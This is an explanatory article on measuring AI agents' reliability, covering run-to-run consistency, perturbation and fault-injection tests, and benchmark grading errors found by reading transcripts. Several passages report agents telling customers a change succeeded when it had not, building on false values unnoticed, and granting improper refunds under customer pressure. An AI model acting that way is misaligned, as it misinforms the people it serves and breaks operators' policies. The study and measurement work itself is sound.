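DeepSWE-preview solved over half of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but it solved fewer than one in six in all five. Devstral-2 was more consistent in nano-agent, a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote. In R2E-Gym, the same model averaged 34.9%, nearly 29 points lower than in nano-agent and a far larger difference than chance produced.

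### How many runs separate two configurations

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, built four scientific tasks in which an agent can use published specialist models, such as one that helps estimate a galaxy's redshift from images. They varied the information the agent received, whether it reasoned in writing and kept that reasoning, how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer, its time limit and the size of its language model. This gave 432 configurations per task, and they ran each one five times.

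In 42% of the configurations, the agent finished within the time limit in some runs but not in others. Among runs that clearly beat a trivial answer, 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration and 46% from differences between configurations.

The researchers used this share to work out how many runs a fair comparison needs. If differences between configurations explain a share r of the variance in single-run scores, then for averages over n runs they explain

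n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With r = 0.461 and n = 5 this is 0.81, just above the conventional threshold of 0.8. The exact number of runs needed is 4.7, which the paper rounds to "about five". If every finished run counts, r falls to 0.394 and the answer rises to 6.2. These are pooled figures for the three tasks on which the specialist model is stronger than the language model, and the separate tasks differ widely:

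| Task | Runs needed, all finished runs | Runs needed, genuine attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising promoters in DNA | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Predicting RNA structure | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Estimating galaxy redshift | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Astronomy questions | 9.6 | 54.0 |

The astronomy questions need 54 runs because the configurations all scored about the same. Nearly every agent used the specialist model, although it was worse at the questions than the agent's own language model. Five runs are enough, on average, to rank a set of very different configurations, but a developer testing whether a one-sentence change to a prompt helped is closer to the astronomy case. Five runs also leave a lot of uncertainty about any single configuration. On the redshift task, the 95% interval for a configuration's average score is about ±92% of the gap between a trivial answer's score and the specialist model's.

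Giving the agent more information had the largest effect on all three tasks where the specialist was worth using, ahead of the size of the language model. Telling the agent to check its work had almost no effect. Claude Sonnet 5, however, gained more from extra time than from extra information. A score or consistency figure therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt, time limit and scaffold, and anyone who changes one of these needs to measure again.

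Some leaderboards have adopted repeated runs. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, specifies five runs per task and shows a margin of error beside each score. In mid-2026 its two leading agents scored 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0, effectively a tie.

### How the Princeton study measures consistency

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton treat variation between runs as a property of the agent worth scoring, whereas the researchers above treat it mostly as noise in measuring an average. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, using one scaffold per benchmark. The temperature was 0 except for reasoning models, which ran at their default settings. These models write out a chain of thought before answering.

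Their consistency score weights outcomes, actions and resources equally. The outcome part is the formula given earlier, (2p − 1)², which gives 0.36 for a success rate of 80% and 1 for constant failure.

With few runs, the formula makes agents look more consistent than they are. Take an agent that succeeds or fails by the flip of a fair coin, which should score 0. Five runs can't split evenly. A 3–2 split scores 0.04, a 4–1 split 0.36 and a 5–0 split 1, and these occur with probabilities 20/32, 10/32 and 2/32, so the average score is 0.2. For a true success rate p and K runs, the expected score is

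(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

An agent with a true success rate of 80% scores 0.49 on average when the score is computed from five runs, instead of 0.36. Multiplying the score's shortfall from 1 by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, removes the bias. For five runs, this factor is 1.25. The Princeton team deliberately describes the runs it observed and doesn't estimate the underlying rate. This is reasonable as long as nobody compares its scores with scores from a different number of runs.

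An earlier version of the formula had a worse fault, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. It gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs were not unanimous, so a 4–1 split counted the same as a 3–2 split. Old scores can still be read as the share of tasks with a unanimous result. Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* evidently still used that version in June 2026, since all its outcome scores are multiples of 1/26 and the benchmark has 26 tasks. The scores for its 13 agents range from 0.31 to 0.77, which means that the least consistent agent got the same result in all five runs on 8 tasks, and the most consistent on 20.

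For actions, the researchers compare each pair of runs in two ways. They first compare how often the agent used each type of action. They then compare the sequences by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Suppose an agent looks up the customer, the order and the product and then records a return, and in the next run looks up the product before the order. The mix of actions is identical, so the first score is 1. Two of the four actions must be replaced to make the sequences match, so the second score is 0.5.

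Resources include cost, time and the number of calls to the model or its tools. An agent scores about 0.82 if its costs vary between runs by 20% of their average.

### What the Princeton study found

In the tracker's corrected table, which averages the two benchmarks, consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 for outcomes, from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions, and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents choose similar actions from run to run but carry them out in varying order. Some of the gap between the mix and order scores comes from how they are defined, because two runs with the same order always have the same mix, but not the reverse. Resource use also varied considerably, and for most models it became less predictable as GAIA tasks got harder.

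Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more. Another possible explanation for part of this is that the outcome formula gives a high score to a weak agent that fails most tasks every time. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeds in only 16.7% of runs, yet its outcome consistency is 0.80, compared with 0.71 for an agent that succeeds in 71.1%. Repeated failure doesn't raise the scores for actions in this way, and those scores give the researchers' explanation some support. An agent with 44.2% accuracy scores 0.88 for the consistency of its mix of actions and 0.76 for their order, while the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores 0.79 and 0.63.

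The study's main conclusion is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose quickly. Its overall reliability score, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness to perturbation, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

The improvement in reliability looks small partly because of the scale. The tracker's least accurate agent already has an overall reliability of 0.69, so no agent can score more than 0.31 higher. The highest score is 0.87, which cuts the distance from a perfect score from 0.31 to 0.13, or by more than half. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. The results support the claim that reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy on these scales, but they don't show that the two are unrelated.

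In late November 2026, Princeton University's tracker still listed the same 15 agents. The latest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It had no results for later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, which could differ. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker's figures may not be directly comparable with the study's earlier ones, because the team has since blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them and copies on public websites.

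### Whether agents know when they have failed

An inconsistent agent would be easier to use if it could identify its own failed runs. To test whether agents can do this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after each run how confident it was that it had succeeded. They scored calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and discrimination, which is the chance that a successful run gets a higher confidence than a failed one. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs and always says it is 80% sure has perfect calibration, but its discrimination is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A shop could not use that agent's confidence to choose which returns to check.

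Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Across both benchmarks, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent is one of the two that score 0.54.

The overall predictability score doesn't show this weakness. It is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 or 0) over all runs. The most accurate agent scores 0.81, but it would have scored 0.84 if it had stated 80% confidence after every run. The agent at the top of the tracker, with an accuracy of 74.6%, scores 0.84, which is better than the 0.81 it would get with a constant answer.

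Even good discrimination has limited use when actions are hard to reverse, because the question comes after the run. A shop can use it to choose which refunds to review, but only after the agent has issued them.

### Whether enough accuracy makes reliability moot

Whether an agent's failures follow a pattern hardly matters if it almost never fails. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that always succeeds, since it is also perfectly consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think reliability stops being an issue only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that work unsupervised where mistakes have serious consequences. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to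 reach that accuracy.

Current scores allow a rough test of this. An average success rate limits how inconsistent an agent can be. If the average is a, pass^8 lies between a⁸ and a, the values for agents like A and B earlier: A had the same chance on every task, and B always solved some and never the rest. The best scores mentioned above give these limits:

| Benchmark | Top score | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
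|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | 99.1% | 93% | 99.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% | 66% | 95.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.4% | 23% | 83.4% |
| τ³-bench banking | 51.3% | 0.5% | 51.3% |

The objection already has some force for the telecom tasks, where a consistency measure can add little. On the banking tasks, however, an operator can learn almost nothing from the average score about how many tasks the agent can do dependably. Office work looks more like banking than telecom. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 69% on a test of business workflows, where the score is the share of each task's objectives that the agent completes.

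Even 99.1% falls well short of the proposed threshold. It means 9 failures in 1,000 runs, compared with 1 in 1,000 at 99.9% and 1 in 100,000 at 99.999%. Whether a shop needs to reach the threshold depends on how serious the failures are. A rate of 99.1% may be plenty for returns that staff can correct in a minute, but it would be alarming for payments between bank accounts. The threshold reflects the researchers' judgement about high-stakes work, and in the post they don't derive it from the consequences of any particular failure.

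The post also considers whether slow progress might be fast enough. A straight line through the reliability scores available at the time would have reached 100% in about three years. The post rejects this extrapolation, predicting that each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. The tracker's data can't settle this yet, because five runs per task are too few to distinguish 99% reliability from 99.9%.

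### When variation is welcome

Another objection is that people sometimes want an agent to vary. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be useless despite its consistency. An agent that can approach a problem in several ways may also cope better when one of them is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can reweight or leave out any measure in the framework that conflicts with their purpose.

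This is a fair answer for someone choosing an agent for one job, but it weakens the overall score as a way to rank agents in general. By default, similarity of actions makes up a third of the consistency score, so an agent loses points if it sometimes reaches the same correct refund by a second good method. An auditor who has to check that every refund followed the same procedure might want that penalty, but most customers would not notice which method the agent used.

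Variation can raise accuracy. In the coding experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0, using the same scaffold. Temperature made no real difference for Devstral-2. A developer who lowered the temperature to 0 to make DeepSWE-preview more predictable would have lost about a third of its successes, and its scores would still have varied from run to run. The Princeton researchers suggest, more speculatively, that an agent could explore different strategies during development and then follow one fixed plan in use.

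### What stays the same between runs

Repeated runs measure how much an agent's results vary on an existing task. There is strong evidence that they vary, from several teams using different models and scaffolds on tasks in customer service, software, web research and science.

Nearly everything else stays fixed, including the goal, the starting data and the tools. In τ-bench, the customer's wording varies between runs, but the simulated customer and its instructions stay the same. The Princeton study uses a single scaffold per benchmark, although Devstral-2's score nearly halved when Bjarnason and colleagues moved it to a different scaffold. An agent could therefore give the same correct result in all five runs of every task and still fail when the shop renames a field in its order database.

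## What perturbation and fault-injection experiments found

Renaming a database field is one of the milder perturbations for an agent. Rabanser and colleagues tested changes of this kind on the airline tasks from τ-bench. They renamed flight_number to flightNumber, wrote 14:00 as 2:00 PM and wrapped each tool's reply in an extra layer of labels. In Princeton's table of scores for 13 agents, *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, nine kept their full success rate after these changes, and the other four kept between 72% and 93% of it.

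Other experiments found much larger losses. In one, a model's successes fell by more than half. The results differ partly because the testers changed different things, and partly because few repeated their runs often enough to separate the effect of a change from ordinary variation between runs.

### How testers build a perturbed task

In one of Gupta's tasks, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer named Bob. The database holds two flights, priced at 500 and 300. The run passes if the final database contains a confirmed reservation in Bob's name on the cheaper flight. A tester can swap in synonyms, write the date differently, add an irrelevant remark or have the customer correct himself halfway through. The same check works for all these variations because it ignores the wording of both the request and the agent's reply.

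Professional tasks need more preparation. Xu and colleagues describe a task in which a company buys a smaller one and the agent must calculate how much value the purchase adds. The market values the buyer at 17.1 times its yearly earnings, and the buyer pays 4.5 times earnings for the smaller company, which earns $466 million. The answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million.

To perturb this task, a language model deleted the figure 17.1 from the notes the agent receives about an earlier conversation. The correct answer stayed the same, because the agent could still find the figure in a slide deck or ask the simulated user for it. In the run that Xu and colleagues trace, the agent did not look for the figure or ask for it. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097.0, which is the price of the purchase.

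Such edits are harder to spot than most everyday slips, because the editing model is prompted to make a change that a careless agent will follow and a careful one will notice, and to avoid words that might give the change away. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took its types of error from logs of real conversations between users and agents, but went further by tuning the error generator until a strong reference agent failed as often as possible on tasks that were still solvable. Drops in success measured this way can show which agent copes better with the same difficulties, but they can't predict how large the drop will be in ordinary use, where errors aren't chosen to do the most damage.

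### Rewording a request

Gupta ran 20 short tasks with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Each model ran in ReAct, a scaffold that alternates between reasoning and acting, and in Reflexion, which also has the agent reflect on its failures. Every task ran at three levels of rewording, with and without injected faults, and twice in each condition, for 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs tested separate types of fault, bringing the total to 1,280. The reliability surface R(k, ε, λ) therefore has six measured points for each model and scaffold, all at k = 2.

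Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 (88.1%) at the strongest level of rewording. GPT-4o's successes fell from 152 to 142. If the runs were independent, a fall as large as Gemini's would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

But the 160 runs come from 20 tasks with eight runs each, so two tasks that always failed when reworded would add 16 failures. The experiment is good evidence that some requests in this set became harder for both models when reworded, and only weak evidence that rewording generally lowers agents' success rates by about nine percentage points. Half of the runs at each level also included injected faults, so the 96.9% is not quite a clean baseline.

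Gupta also concludes that ReAct, the simpler scaffold, is more robust than Reflexion. With Gemini, rewording reduced ReAct's successes from 78 to 72 in 80 runs and Reflexion's from 77 to 69, leaving them three runs apart. Gupta further concludes that a benchmark score of 90% means 70% to 80% in production, but the experiment includes no production data.

Rabanser and colleagues tested rewording on far more models. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried customer, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On the airline tasks, agents kept between 74% and 100% of their success rate, and five of the 13 kept less than 90%. The same kind of rewording caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA, which consists of web research questions. The researchers suggest that the airline tools allow few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage,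 whereas misreading a research question can lead an agent to run a different search. The airline results may also differ because τ-bench's simulated customers already vary their wording, so the ordinary success rate includes some of the loss.

### A robustness score that can hide changes

The Princeton robustness score is the ratio of two overall success rates, capped at 1, so it can miss changes in individual tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, once with the original wording and once with a paraphrase, and the results are as follows:

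| | Succeeds when reworded | Fails when reworded |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds originally** | 70 | 10 |
| **Fails originally** | 10 | 10 |

The agent succeeds on 80 tasks in each run, so it gets a perfect robustness score of 80/80. But the result changes on a fifth of the tasks, because in the second run ten tasks that had succeeded now fail and ten that had failed now succeed.

The paraphrases may not have caused those 20 changes, though. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would get different results on about 32 of the 100 tasks if it ran the original wording twice. To judge robustness task by task, a tester needs to compare the number of results that change after rewording with the number that change between two runs of the original wording.

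Capping the score at 1 biases it downward. If an agent happens to do better under perturbation, the gain isn't counted, so chance can only lower the score. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each of the 26 airline tasks, reworded or not, would score below 0.95 about one time in five when tested with five ordinary runs and five paraphrases per task. Small differences near the top of Princeton's table therefore mean little. The least accurate agent in the table, which succeeds in only 32.1% of runs, scores a perfect 1.00 for both paraphrases and faults because its success rate didn't fall under either, though its successes may have been on different tasks.

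### Faults with an error message

In Princeton's table, 12 of the 13 agents score at least 0.95 for coping with injected faults. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle real technical failures better than changes in wording. The way they injected the faults partly explains this result.

The fault-injection software selects 20% of tool calls for a fault. Nine in ten of these faults are explicit errors, such as a timeout, a server error or a refused connection. But according to the published pseudocode, the software then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent sees a fault in about 2% of its calls. In a task with ten tool calls, about four runs in five would contain no visible fault. The high scores show that agents do well when the software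 around them handles most errors, but are weak evidence of the agents' own ability to recover.

In Gupta's experiment, the faults went straight to the agent. The 320 runs that tested separate types of fault gave these results:

| Injected fault | Failed runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts | 1 |
| Incomplete replies | 2 |
| A mixture of faults | 3 |
| Rate limits | 5 |

Gupta ranks rate limits, which refuse an agent's requests when it has sent too many, as the most harmful fault. However, a gap as wide as the one between rate limits and timeouts would arise by chance about 21% of the time. Gupta also suggests that a variety of faults may help agents adapt, because the mixture caused fewer failures than rate limits alone, but the difference was only two runs.

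The paper's own figures also do not support its claim that faults do more damage than rewording. In those figures, faults and rewording each caused a loss of 7.5 points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion. The agents succeeded in 309 of these 320 runs, so faults of this kind seldom stopped them from finishing short tasks.

### Faults without one

A tool can also fail without producing an error. It may return an old price, leave an item out of a list or report a change that it never made. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the two kinds of fault in 1,920 runs, using six models and 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading. Software around the tools injected at most one fault per run: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a plausible wrong value. To create a wrong value, it might change a number by 20% to 60% or drop an item from a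 list.

A language model then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the tool's reply as a problem. The model was not told which runs contained a fault, and its judgments matched a human reader's in 86% of the cases both coded.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

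The three faults with error messages scored within a point of one another, even though they call for different responses. The agent can retry after a timeout, but it needs a new plan if the tool is gone. Agents seem to respond to the error message itself. The last row of the table shows that agents also report some problems when nothing is wrong, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a fault.

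Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in how often they recovered. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference, though a more specific instruction might.

Other experiments support this. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), agents' recovery rate was 37.15% lower for faults hidden in the content of a reply than for explicit errors. Wang and colleagues included false and misleading tool outputs among the errors they tested. On τ²-bench, the average success rate across their models fell from about 0.64 to 0.42 with faulty tools and to 0.56 with difficult users. The Princeton result was the reverse, with wording doing more damage than faulty tools, but the Princeton faults were mostly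 explicit errors and few reached the agent. On VitaBench, another set of interactive tasks, faulty tools and difficult users did about equal damage.

The worst fault for the shop is probably a tool that reports success without doing anything. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) created this fault in τ-bench's airline tasks. When the agent asked to change a reservation, the tool reported success but left the reservation unchanged. Agents relied on the false reply in 101 of 141 runs, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed.

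In 84 of the 101 runs, the agent didn't recheck the reservation before relying on the false reply. In 57 of these it never looked at the reservation again, and in 27 it looked only afterward. A developer could address this by making the software read the reservation back after every change. In the remaining 17 runs, the agent already had the unchanged reservation in front of it and disregarded that evidence.

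In another test, He and colleagues changed the return date of a round trip so that it no longer fitted the outbound flight. The agents could have detected the error because the same reply gave the outbound date, but they used the wrong return date in all 149 runs.

### Altered instructions, notes and tool descriptions

Xu and colleagues altered what agents are told before and during a task. They applied three types of change to each of four targets, making 12 kinds of edit, such as removing a step from the written procedure or describing a tool falsely. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once in the original form and once with each kind of edit. The benchmarks were APEX-Agents, which gives partial credit on tasks in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon, which grades tasks across ordinary software applications as pass or fail.

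| Model | APEX-Agents, original → altered | Toolathlon, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 34.0 → 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 32.0 → 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 32.0 → 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 28.0 → 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 32.0 → 23.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 24.0 → 16.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 16.0 → 8.3 |
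| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 12.0 → 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 16.0 → 7.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 24.0 → 18.7 |
| **Average** | **70.3 → 55.0** | **25.0 → 18.4** |

The average relative loss was 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Every model scored lower on both benchmarks after the edits. If the edits had no effect, the probability of a drop in all 20 comparisons would be about one in a million, so the overall effect is real, at least for these tasks.

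The losses of individual models are much less certain, because each original score comes from a single run of 25 tasks. GLM-5.2's original score of 16.0 on Toolathlon represents four successes, and its relative loss is 56%. The loss would have been 41% with three successes and 65% with five. The ten models' rankings on the two benchmarks were also almost unrelated. The three most capable models lost less on average than the others, but the link between capability and robustness was weak and not statistically significant.

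The most harmful kind of edit depended on the task. In the five models with a full breakdown, changes to the written procedure did the most damage on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other edit. An agent that receives an incomplete request has to notice that information is missing and ask for it, and a team could test that skill separately.

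Altered inputs also made some successful runs more expensive. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average (tokens are the word fragments that providers charge for). The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase, and a pass-or-fail score counts them the same as any other success.

In the same model, a false description of a tool reduced successes by a net 4 in 19 runs. Removing a tool reduced them by 1 in 19, and adding a non-existent one by 1 in 23. A falsely described tool still runs and gives no error, so the fault is harder to notice than a missing tool. These counts are too small to establish the difference on their own, but they are consistent with the larger experiments on silent faults.

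Xu and colleagues read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that any value or conclusion might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it stated a problem plainly but gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source. It never suspected that its instructions, notes or tools might be wrong. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and build on it. The audit covers only failures, so it can't show how often the agent noticed a problem and recovered.

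### How much of a drop is ordinary variation

With one run of each version of a task, a tester can't tell whether the edit caused a failure or the agent would have failed anyway. The Toolathlon part of the audit offers some indirect evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 7 of the 25 original tasks, then failed 20 of its 84 runs on altered versions of those 7. These failures account for almost exactly the whole fall in its score, from 28.0 to 21.4, so it can have passed hardly any altered versions of tasks it had originally failed. Chance would normally produce changes in both directions, so the edits probably caused most of the 20 failures.

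On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 41 points, the largest fall in the study, but the audit found only ten runs that went from success to failure. Those ten could lower the average over 300 altered runs by at most 3.3 points. Most of the loss must have come from other runs, perhaps ones that earned less partial credit, but the audit doesn't explain it.

Kraishan measured ordinary variation directly by comparing pairs of fault-free runs, which left the simulated system in the same final state only 63.3% of the time (95% interval 53% to 73%). A faulted run counted as recovered if its final state matched that of a separate fault-free run by the same model. Agents recovered in about 60% of runs after a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value, close to the rate for fault-free pairs. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the recovery rate, to 39.9%. The interval around the fault-free figure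 is wide enough that the other faults could still have had a modest effect.

This result also shows that checking only the final state can miss errors. Agents failed to detect the wrong value in 41% of runs, yet the final state was about as likely to be right as after a timeout. An agent can misinform a customer by passing on a false account balance without changing the database.

The number of repeats varies widely between these studies:

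| Study | Runs of each task per model |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1 original and 1 with each kind of edit |
| Gupta | 2 in each condition, for each scaffold |
| Kraishan | 2 in each condition |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 5 original and 1 with each of 5 paraphrases |

Averaging over many tasks can show whether a type of change does harm overall, even with few repeats of each task. But a shop that wants to know whether one particular task, such as processing a return, has become less reliable needs many repeats of that task. Detecting a fall in its success rate from 80% to 60% takes about 80 runs in each condition, far more than any of these studies used.

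### Changes the tests leave out

A perturbation test can only include changes that somebody thought of. In May 2026, *AgentRobustBench* (2026) listed several that it did not yet cover, including invented data, outdated results and tools that report success without doing anything. A study five months later tested the last of these. Such lists grow as people report faults, but a live system can still fail in ways nobody has anticipated.

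The tests also tend to change one thing at a time. Kraishan introduced one fault per run, after which all the tools worked normally. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) perturbs each stage of a single tool call and leaves out chains of calls that depend on one another. Gupta did combine rewording with faults, and reports that Gemini succeeded 84.0% of the time under the hardest combination. But that condition had 80 runs, in 40 pairs, and no whole number of successful runs or pairs gives 84.0%, so the figure needs correcting. None of these experiments covers changes that build up over months of use.

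A less obvious gap is that tests which keep the correct answer the same can't catch an agent that has learned to book the same flight every time. If the price of Bob's cheaper flight rose from 300 to 600, that agent would still book it, even though the other flight costs 500. The recorded script that replayed clicks without checking what was on the screen had the same weakness. Shops often change their prices and refund rules, so they also need some tests in which the correct answer changes. These are harder to build because each one needs a new answer key.

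Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate attacks. An attacker looks for the one wording that works, so an average over five random paraphrases is weak evidence of how an agent would fare under attack. An attacker may also want a different outcome, such as a refund to somebody else's account, and a grader that checks only whether the original task succeeded could miss that.

Testing known changes does, however, make failures easier to diagnose. If a tester alters one thing and success falls by more than it does between ordinary runs, the tester knows what caused the fall and what to fix. From Kraishan's result for missing tools, a developer can learn to provide a substitute or have the agent report that it can't continue. If the wording, tools and data had all changed at once, as they might in a live shop, the developer would know only that success had fallen. Identifying the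 cause this way requires measuring ordinary variation first, which most of these studies don't do adequately.

How much a change matters depends on how often it occurs as well as on its effect. Suppose a shop's agent makes 10,000 runs a month. If a tool goes missing in one run in 1,000, Kraishan's figures suggest that the missing tool would spoil two or three runs a month. If a tool returns a plausible wrong value in one run in 20, the agent would miss the error in about 200 of those 500 runs. The shop would have to get these frequencies from its own logs, and plausible wrong values are the faults that its logs are least likely to record.

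## What transcripts show that pass or fail hides

The grader can also produce plausible but wrong values. Testers compute pass^k, consistency and robustness from its verdicts, so its mistakes affect all three.

If a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct runs at random, an agent that never makes a mistake has a pass^8 of 0.98⁸, or 85%. These scattered failures may prompt someone to investigate. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the tasks instead, the agent fails those tasks every time. After eight failures in eight runs, such a task looks like one the agent can't do. More runs strengthen that impression, and the consistency formula gives the task a perfect score of 1.

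### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

In five of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the answer key requires the agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's written policy doesn't allow it to cancel. An agent that follows the policy and refuses therefore fails every run, while one that ignores the policy can pass every run and get a pass^8 of 100%.

These five are among the faults that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found by reading transcripts. They judged half of the airline tasks faulty:

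| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key expects a forbidden cancellation |
| Ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer | 8 | Nothing specifies which reservation to cancel |
| Error in the database, tools or grading | 8 | The upgrade tool changes the price but not the cabin |

Leaving out the 25 faulty tasks, half of the benchmark, raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, from 20.8% to 40.0%, although the agents' behaviour was the same. Since 20.8% of 50 tasks is 10.4 and 40.0% of 25 is 10, the average agent solved almost none of the faulty tasks in all five runs. The pass^5 score on the full benchmark counted those failures against the agents.

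The corrected figure may still be too high. Kirgis and colleagues flagged tasks as suspicious if agents almost never passed them, or if more capable agents failed them more often. They then gave two language models a rubric for labelling transcripts, with an instruction to stop if the run had passed. This method could find correct runs graded as failures, but not faulty runs graded as passes. The AgentPerturb audit had a similar limit because it covered only failures.

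Other benchmarks have both understated and overstated agents' performance. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. They also cite a study by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench fixes that pass the unit tests. Many of those fixes are hard to read or ignore the project's standards, which the tests don't check.

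### How to read transcripts systematically

Kirgis and colleagues call their method log analysis and give four principles for it:

1. Decide what the analysis is meant to test: whether the score reflects ability, whether the ability will carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. The choice determines which mistakes matter. Someone looking for deleted databases can easily check each suspected case by hand, so the search should above all avoid missing any.
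2. Make sure that the logs contain what the question requires. A reviewer can't tell whether an agent broke the rules without the full instructions it received.
3. Write a rubric, refine it on example transcripts, and compare its labels with people's labels on transcripts that played no part in the refining.
4. Count how often the behaviour occurs in passed runs and in failed ones. If agents cheat only in runs that they fail anyway, the cheating doesn't inflate their scores. A claim that some behaviour causes failure needs an experiment.

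The researchers did not fully follow the third principle in their τ-bench audit. Their models first listed suspect tasks, and they then checked every task by hand, so the human labels used as the standard were not independent of the models.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmark authors can't rely only on writing better tasks, because nobody can foresee every way an agent will approach a long task. The τ-bench audit suggests that people find out which tasks need fixing by reading transcripts. Many of the 25 faults are ordinary slips, such as a mismatched date of birth, that survived in a widely used benchmark for well over a year.

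### What changed when Princeton dropped the faulty tasks

The 24 airline tasks that the Princeton study left out are the ones that Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had found faulty in a 2025 audit. Kirgis and colleagues also audited the 50 tasks. The two audits agree on 41, rejecting 20 and accepting 21, but Kirgis and colleagues consider five of Princeton's 26 "clean" tasks faulty. One pair of tasks requires an agent to issue a travel certificate that the policy doesn't permit, but the Amazon team flagged only one of the two.

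Rabanser and colleagues compared their results on the full set and the reduced one. On the reduced set, accuracy rose for all agents, and predictability and safety improved for almost all. The largest gain was in calibration. If the grader fails an agent on half of the tasks whatever it answers, an agent that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has a measured success rate of only 45%, so it looks badly overconfident.

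Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, and their formulas may explain why. Dropping a task that every run fails removes a perfect consistency score from the average. Tasks that the agent always fails add nothing to the numerator or denominator of the robustness ratio. Suppose the agent always fails 20 out of 100 tasks because of a bad answer key, and rewording cuts its successes on the other 80 from 60 to 45. Its robustness is 45/60, or 0.75, with or without the faulty tasks.

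If the grader wrongly passes those 20 tasks in every run, the measured robustness rises to 65/80, or 0.81. Wrong passes therefore make an agent look more robust than it is, and audits of failed runs can't find them.

### Equal scores, different failures

Even a correct grade omits information about what went wrong. In 13 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues accepted, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. The researchers used a language model to find runs in which the agent at first had grounds to refuse but gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. They did not count mistakes the customer had not pressed for.

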